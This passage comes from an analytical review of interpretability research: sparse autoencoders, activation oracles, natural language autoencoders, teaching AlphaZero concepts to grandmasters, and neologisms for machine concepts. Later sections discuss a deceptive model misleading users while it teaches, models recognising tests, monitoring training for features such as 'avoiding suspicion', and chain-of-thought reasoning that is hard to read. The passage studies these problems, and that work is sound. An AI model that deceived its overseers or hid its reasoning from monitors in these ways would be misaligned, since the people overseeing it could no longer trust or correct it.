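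The labels for unshared features scored lower on average, but some scored very well. In one dictionary, the label of a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865 on detection, and the other dictionary had no similar feature. The network may have far more real features than either dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. Or perhaps there are many equally good ways to divide up the activations, none of which is the network's own. Paulo and Belrose favour something like the second view and call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", though their data seem compatible with both.

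The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had.

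Many of the duplicates were finer versions of a single feature, but some combined several features, because training penalises an SAE for activating many features at once. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination and activate only "blue square", which reduces the penalty. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to separate such combinations. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

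The description "blue square" would get an excellent score in this example, although the network treats colour and shape separately. Researchers therefore cannot count a model's concepts by counting features, and the 30 million features that Amodei mentions partly reflect the size of the dictionaries. An SAE might also merge two ordinary concepts that people would never think to put together, and the resulting feature would be hard to name even though nothing in the network is unfamiliar.

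### What dictionaries leave out

In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2, an ordinary SAE with about 160 features active per token explained 85% of the variance, which left 15% without labels. But variance is a poor measure of how many concepts are missing. Suppose a concept is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. A dictionary without it would lose only about 0.0001% of the total variance. Korznikov and colleagues showed the same problem in artificial 100-dimensional activations, which they built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The features the SAEs found were almost exclusively the most common ones.

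In this test the features were active independently of each other, which is unrealistic, though the team argues that real data would be even harder. If real dictionaries have the same bias, they are best at finding concepts that are very common in human text. Rare concepts that only the model has would be among those they are most likely to miss.

### Features without a good label

An alien concept that did make it into a dictionary should show up as a feature that no one can label well. But there are many ordinary reasons for a bad score:

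- The SAE may have merged unrelated things or captured only part of a concept.
- The explainer may have seen too few passages, or only the strongest activations.
- The scorer may have misapplied a good label.

Paulo and Belrose had labels written for every feature in the Pythia dictionaries. The labels averaged 0.72 on detection, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Most features without a close partner in the other dictionary had low or middling scores. This suggests that many of the hard-to-label features are accidents of one training run, though some could be rare concepts that only one run found.

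A much better candidate for an alien concept would be a feature that reappears with different seeds and dictionary sizes, that affects the network's behaviour, and that the best available explainer still cannot describe. The explainer's strength matters because GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might easily label some features that these two cannot. None of these audits searched for features that meet all these conditions, so their scores, high or low, are not evidence for or against alien concepts.

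Some researchers avoid the labelling problem by choosing the concepts first. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the tests with random parts, wrote one-sentence descriptions of 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honest effort and gaming a reward. Language models then wrote 2,000 stories for each pair. The researchers subtracted the average activations for one side from those for the other to get a direction with a known meaning, at a cost of about $0.48 a pair. In three families of models, every direction helped find at least one real text that a judge model accepted as an example. This looks like a good way to monitor familiar concepts, though like any probe it cannot discover unfamiliar ones.

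### Models that answer questions about activations

Newer systems turn activations directly into text, without using a dictionary of features. LatentQA, introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training examples come from conversations in which the target model was given an instruction such as "act like a pirate". The instruction supplies the correct answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", but the fine-tuned model has to answer from the activations alone.

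Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training in the hope of a system that could answer any question. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Any text can supply examples of that task without human labelling. To feed in an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

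$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

An oracle could do well without picking up anything about the target's processing, because activations contain much of the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from activations, and the same kind of model without that training answered 64% correctly from the text. For Ministral, the figures were 61% from activations and 68% from the text. When Li and colleagues made the two models' knowledge differ, the answers often reflected the oracle's knowledge rather than the target's.

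A harder test for oracles uses secrets that appear nowhere in the input. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, which contained none of the secrets. It named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that uses a model's internals. The oracle was usually wrong, but its success rate is hard to explain as reconstruction of the prompt, so oracles do sometimes extract information from the activations.

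*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that improved training made invented details and vague answers less common but did not eliminate them. The paper also suggests asking the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight out of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but meant discarding about four-fifths of the cases.

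### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answering systems need examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

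$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher reward for closer reconstructions. For three Claude models, the trained NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance.

This error does not measure whether the text is readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The team prevented this by first training the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read each text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point, and then penalising the verbaliser for departing from their style. The descriptions therefore use recognisable human terms largely because the researchers trained the verbaliser to do so, and their readability is not evidence that the activations consist of human concepts.

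Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions, or translating them into French, made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a hidden code. They also changed the meaning of a description and tested the effect on the target model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

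Individual statements are much less reliable. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements one at a time and found that removing true statements harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the pattern was noisy. Removing a false statement on the right topic also did more harm than removing an irrelevant one, so a wrong title can evidently help the reconstructor by pointing it to the right subject.

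This supports Šekrst and Geld's central objection, that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. They also think the steering experiments prove less than they seem to, because an edit that changes behaviour shows that the altered state affects the output, but not whether that state is a belief, a trace of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. That seems right, though the same uncertainty applies to interventions on SAE features.

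In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the model Qwen3-8B. Qwen was better at judging when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language, from the NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser may have added some inferences, but the descriptions clearly contained more than a summary the model could already give. However, after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even though reconstruction, the training goal, kept improving.

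Rewarding true statements in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser's descriptions became vague. A judge can check only statements about the input text, because nobody has a list of true statements about what a model is thinking.

Alien concepts would be harder to find with NLAs than with SAE dictionaries. An SAE feature that nobody can name stays in the dictionary with a poor score, and researchers can go back to it. An NLA always produces fluent English, so it would have to describe an unfamiliar concept in familiar words or omit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. An omitted concept would show up only in the 20–40% of variance that the NLA fails to recover, mixed with everything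 else it missed.

### A model's understanding and a person's

Heap and colleagues used the same Llama model to write and judge labels, and Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both. A high score in these tests means that a model could use the label to make predictions, but not necessarily that a person could. The label might require specialist knowledge, or the two copies of the model might read an ordinary phrase in the same unusual way.

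People and models sometimes agree closely about what a description says. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 NLA descriptions for whether they implied that the model knew it was being tested, and their grades matched the automatic grader's 97% of the time. But that was a narrow question about the meaning of a text. None of these audits gave people a feature's label and asked them for the same predictions that the scorer makes, which researchers would have to do to find out whether people understand the feature from its label.

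This gap will probably matter more as explainers improve. A label with several pages of technical exceptions could score almost perfectly when a strong model is the judge, but few people could apply it.

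## Experiments that teach people a machine's concepts

People often learn unfamiliar concepts, usually from examples and with a teacher's help. A feature that nobody can label today might therefore represent a concept that people could learn to use. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, and researchers can check whether a lesson changes the moves a player finds.

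### Finding candidate concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They released a longer preprint in 2023.

AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Its search procedure uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations before the program chooses a move. In their earlier probing study, McGrath and colleagues examined only the network. Schut and colleagues used both the network and the search because they wanted concepts that motivate plans, and a plan unfolds over several moves.

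They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. They also assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another because the preferred line contains more of some concept. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a line that the search rejected. The team looked for the solution to

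$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best answer without getting stuck on a worse one. The vector $v = 0$ satisfies every inequality as written, so a working version needs a margin or scaling to exclude it.

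The lines were 5 or 10 moves long. The team left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off from the preferred one a few moves later, which gave them more inequalities. But the main layer they studied has 16,384 numbers, so a huge range of vectors still satisfies the inequalities from a single position, and many of those vectors could fit by chance.

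The method worked on human concepts with known labels. In the preprint by Schut and colleagues, vectors from this layer satisfied the inequalities for 99% of new examples when the concept was a type of piece and 92% when it was a strategic theme. Ten examples were often enough for the pieces. Pushing the activations along the vector for a strategic theme could also help the network solve more puzzles on that theme, so at least some of the vectors affect play.

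### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

To find unfamiliar concepts, the team used positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late in its training. The team then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network:

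1. Find "prototypes", positions in which the candidate vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one.
2. Take as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the others, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

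This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty, compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. The team fed both sets through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set's activations varied. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the originals.

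The evidence for novelty is indirect. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may have made them easier to reconstruct from those games than from human games. And grandmasters could recognise a concept but rarely use it in their games because it is hard to apply with the clock running.

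One of the surviving concepts involves the move Qc1. White has aimed its queen and rooks at a weakened Black king on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, retreating the queen to White's first row. The queen can then go to c4, and the other pieces regroup on the left. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's analysis it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster given this puzzle chose Rxh5. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

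### What the grandmasters learned

The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of a world title, but does not link their names to scores. Each player studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words.

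| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be consistent with a final score of 7 out of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards.

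Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems to be a mistake. With eight rises and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, and the p-value is about 0.02 at best. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

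The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the study had no control group. The players may just have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level already do so routinely. That is reasonable, but their results with student networks make the worry more serious. Even on random positions, networks trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than networks trained on random positions. The networks therefore seem to learn something general about strong play from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to separate general improvement from learning the concept.

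A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, which is an imperfect measure of understanding. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster understood why, but called the move wrong in practice because Black could have kept playing without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent, which gave it no incentive to play on in this way. A player can therefore understand AlphaZero's concept and still choose a different move because their goals differ. The scores may also understate learning, because players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

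The clearest case of learning involves a concept that Schut and colleagues struggle to describe. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which makes a queen sacrifice possible later. In another, it prepares to push a pawn from in front of its own king. These plans have no obvious common feature, but the grandmaster who studied them solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. If this was more than luck, the player learned to use the concept without a clear description of it. A player who studied a different concept found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards.

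The study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the teachability filter removed most of the candidates. The 97.6% that failed were not necessarily impossible for people to learn. Some probably applied to only one position, and others may already have been familiar. A person might also grasp from a good explanation something that a network fails to learn from a few examples. The team considered only concepts that correspond to a single sparse direction, so it could have missed more complicated ones. At most, the experiment shows that a few of the world's best players can learn some of the concepts a superhuman program uses.

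### A larger trial with a control group

A later trial by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had a control group and 1,155 participants, who needed no special expertise. Participants made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, by collecting 200 on each of the ten moves. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 to reach links worth 400, for a maximum of $7\times 400 - 3\times 50 = 2{,}650$.

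A small neural network discovered this strategy in about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks of links. The team arranged people into 30 groups, each with five "generations" of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. From the second generation onwards, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which ones were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried for themselves. Each person saw only new networks of links, so memorising a route did not help.

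In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups with machines, and in 9 of these it survived in every later generation. The last generation, which was several steps removed from any machine, still scored about 229 points more than its counterpart in the all-human groups. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation also described the strategy in their own words, although nobody would learn from what they wrote.

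This is much stronger evidence than the chess study that people can learn strategies they would almost never discover themselves. But the strategy, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, was not very alien, since anyone who has saved money is familiar with it. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to choose a task of intermediate difficulty. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simple strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Because the task was selected this way, as the chess concepts were filtered, we can infer little from the result about how many machine strategies people could learn.

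### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs outside the laboratory since early 2017, when a strong program based on deep learning became free to use. In one of several studies summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

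To check whether the programs caused this, Shin and colleagues looked at Go players in the Korean army who had no access to them. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The comparison is useful, but army service could have held players back in other ways, such as by leaving them less time to practise.

Players might have improved by copying the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed three centuries of human games and found that players' moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, as copying would produce. But in 2023 Shin and colleagues found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after these programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites their work as an argument that the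 programs improve human reasoning and encourage innovation. The finding is some evidence against pure copying, but a move copied from a program could also look novel the first time a person plays it.

Players have adopted some of the programs' ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, on the standard sequences that Go players learn for the corners of the board. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human sequences, then abandoned some of them for its own, which top players now study and use. Silver also considers AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol part of Go knowledge. Players had learned to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Kim doubts whether people can generalise the idea behind the move. An experiment like the one with the grandmasters could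 test this by giving players new positions in which the same idea works.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess and Go players learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues instead want researchers to coin words (neologisms) for machine concepts.

They think a useful word has to be at the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be needed, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a broad summary of its behaviour conveys too little. Words can also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so a few new ones could express many ideas. The concept also has to be within the learner's reach, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best when a task is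 just beyond what they can do alone.

Hewitt and colleagues say superhuman models will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, in reply to the objection that machine concepts will become more human as models improve. They argue that adversarial examples show people already cannot follow some of what models respond to. They also answer the suggestion that researchers could instead map every feature and circuit in a model, pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still do not understand how it works.

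These are good reasons to want new words, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. If the grandmasters learned anything, they came to understand concepts without having words for them.

### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to create such words inside a language model. The researchers add a new token and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it, with every other weight frozen. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. If $E_w$ is the new embedding, training solves

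$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(x, y_c, y_r)\,],$$

where $x$ is a request that contains the new word, $y_c$ is an answer that shows the concept and $y_r$ is one that does not. The loss $L$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$.

In one test, researchers trained a new word to stand for answers that the model Gemma scores as good. They had Gemma score its own answers and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as training examples. When asked for an "extremely good" recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote in an effusive style. When asked for one that was "extremely not good", again with the new word, it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest. The word therefore worked with "not", although the training examples had never paired the two. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

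In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its newly learned words meant. They first trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each concept. They then asked Gemma for synonyms and put twelve open-ended questions to it. A stronger model condensed the answers to those questions into one long description.

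A model could easily invent its answers to such questions, so the team checked them by replacing the new word in the original request with the synonym or description. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples that the replacement closes:

$$\frac{\text{result with the replacement} - \text{normal result}}{\text{result in the training examples} - \text{normal result}}.$$

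| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves, even though the training examples never described the concepts. But a description can score highly without being accurate. The description for wrong answers contained instructions to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters, and it scored 127% because Gemma's answers were even more wrong than the training examples. A person who read it would expect gibberish from the new word, which may not be what the word usually produces.

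Many of Gemma's synonyms seem to describe the word used to start training more than the concept. Training has to start from an existing embedding, and for short answers the team chose "accurate". Gemma's synonyms for the finished word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For frequent use of "like", the team started from "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

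### "Lack" and machine-only synonyms

In an early, informal experiment, the team trained a new word on single-sentence answers, and Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the research, they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and took this for a failure. Then they tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, the instructions were little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2.

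The same request worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. They give other examples, such as "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

It is unclear how special these words are, since any unusual word in the phrase "Give me a … answer" might shorten a model's replies. "Identical" closed 57% of the gap for short answers. But "record" had no effect on the number of sentences, so not every unusual word works. The best check would be to try many random words and see how often they do as well as "lack". It would also help to give people the same request, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might well write a short one too.

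If the effect is real, it gives more reason to worry that a feature's label can score well with models and still mislead people. Plug-in evaluation cannot detect this because it tests only whether a description works on a model.

The experiments also mostly used concepts that people already had, because the team needed to know the right description. The closest they came to a machine's own concept was a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. This shows that one model can learn a concept based on another model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that a person can.

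### Models as teachers

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which the model itself would teach the user. It would take the initiative in the conversation, and the user would gradually come to understand better how the model works.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new term such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just hard enough to teach the concept. The four grandmasters, by contrast, saw a fixed set of solutions and could not ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest that letting players try out moves against AlphaZero might help them learn more.

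A good test of such lessons would be whether the person can afterwards predict what the model will do in new cases, which is called simulatability. This would measure understanding better than the person's own impression, which can be badly wrong, as people's confidence about DINOv2's features showed. But each person's replies change what the model says next, so no two people receive the same lesson. This makes it hard to compare results or tell which part of a lesson worked. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the human learner. The "lack" example is a reason for caution, because a model might learn from an explanation that would mean nothing to a person.

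The approach also gives up completeness, since a conversation covers only what the user thinks to ask and what the model brings up. For high-stakes work such as checking for deception or hidden goals, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend methods that inspect the model's internals. They see conversation as more useful for teaching people superhuman knowledge and helping them keep up with cooperative models.

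A deceptive model would be a particularly bad teacher, since it could work out what the user believes and which false explanation they would accept. Kim and colleagues reply that a long conversation gives such a model many chances to contradict itself. They also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers change the model's activations while it explains what it is doing, then compare its explanations with the effects. Surgery seems much more promising than conversation alone, because more capable models will probably be better at keeping a false story consistent, while an intervention provides evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty.

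A model can also mislead people when it has no apparent reason to deceive them, as Gemma's poor descriptions of some of its new words show. In chess, a bad lesson is fairly easy to detect because the player can try the idea and see whether it wins. There is no equivalent check on a language model's explanations of its own reasoning, so people would have to test whether the explanations help them predict its behaviour. Someone other than the model should choose the test cases, but a false explanation could still pass if it failed only in rare situations that nobody thought to test.

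## What observation of frontier systems shows

Most of the experiments so far used small or older models, or game-playing programs. The evidence from the strongest current models is less controlled. It comes from what investigators find in the models' activations, the text the models write while working on a problem, and the results they produce. A model could be easy to follow in one of these respects but not in another.

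### Features in system cards

Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview reports how the company tested the model. One chapter covers "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's activations as well as its answers. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, investigators trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The features they named included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion", "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

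*Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*, from the same summary, describes an automatic pipeline that used these features to monitor training. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or distress reached the 99th percentile of their activity. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered the groups for worrying behaviour. The high threshold makes sense if these features resemble the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose label fits its strongest activations best, but it means the search reveals little about what the features do when they are less active.

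Investigators also wanted to know which features caused a particular action, and for this they used gradient attribution. In its usual form, the method estimates the contribution of feature $i$ to an output $y$ as

$$f_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i},$$

which is the feature's strength multiplied by how much the output changes when that strength changes slightly. The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes, so a direct intervention is a better test. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes one. Investigators looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those representations to see whether its behaviour changed.

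As with the edited NLA descriptions, a change in behaviour would not show that the feature's name was right. A feature labelled "awareness of being tested" might represent artificial-sounding scenarios in general. Even a good name may not reveal what a feature does. In Anthropic's analysis of overly aggressive actions, features for "transgressive action" have a "dual role", so an investigator could not safely assume that stronger activation means more of the action.

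Yudkowsky expected a model's concepts about its own goals and reasoning to match human concepts especially badly. The feature named "guilt and shame" may not contradict him because, as Wentworth pointed out, a model may need such concepts just to predict people. The feature is therefore better evidence that the model represents human morality than that it thinks about its own conduct in human terms.

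Some features in a frontier model match human concepts well enough to help investigators find and study bad behaviour. The system cards can't show what share of the model's concepts people understand, because the investigators started from concepts that worried them and could search only for features that someone had recognised. A feature dictionary could yield the same examples even if it also contained a million features that nobody could label. Attribution could help, since it ranks features by their estimated effect whether or not anyone has named them. System cards could usefully report the share of the highest-ranked features that nobody could label.

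### Reasoning that is hard to read

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and so strengthens whatever reasoning tended to come before those answers. Unless training also rewards readable English, the chain of thought might drift away from it.

The best-known measurement of how often a model's reasoning is hard to read turned out to be unreliable. In 2025 a researcher who posts as Jozdien asked R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 100 graduate-level science questions three times each. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. The paper reported that 29.4% of R1's chains of thought scored 7 or more, a range that included complete gibberish.

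R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it. Nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code and a different hosting company, and the gibberish disappeared. The recalculated figures for the original run also differ somewhat from the published ones:

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
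| Share scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's copy also did better on the questions, which suggests that the original host had set up the model badly. No official DeepSeek version was available to confirm this. Jozdien found the new results convincing and agreed that the paper had not supported some of its claims. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had given some high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

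The odd passages do not seem to have helped. About 70% of the least readable attempts gave wrong answers. Hard questions might cause both strange text and mistakes, so nostalgebraist also compared the two hosts on the questions that had produced the worst text. The original host's copy got 78% of them wrong, compared with 48% for the other. This probably exaggerates the difference a little, because the questions were ones on which the first copy happened to do badly. Jozdien replied that strange text could still be better than no text, even if readable reasoning would be better than either. When he sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy, although the two were correlated on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others.

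*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a less subjective measure. It counts length, repetition and backtracking, and also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial chain of thought. This test is closer to simulatability than a grade from GPT-4o, though a weaker model may follow text that a person can't.

The evidence of strange text is firmer for OpenAI's o3, which produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters under the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* cite a study in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears on ordinary web pages. Such words were more common when the model answered science questions than in tests for scheming, so they aren't limited to safety tests. The ratio is so large partly because the word is rare on the web, and it doesn't measure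 what share of the reasoning a person would fail to follow.

According to the commenters, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so a reader who knew the languages could follow many of them. These words were more frequent when the model got stuck in repetitive loops.

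### Why the text becomes strange

The explanation that would matter most for alien concepts fits o3 poorly. Under that explanation, training favours a dense private language in which the model can think better than in English. But a dense language has no obvious use for the same word twice in a row, and one transcript discussed under *The unintelligibility is ours* repeats a 14-word phrase 14 times.

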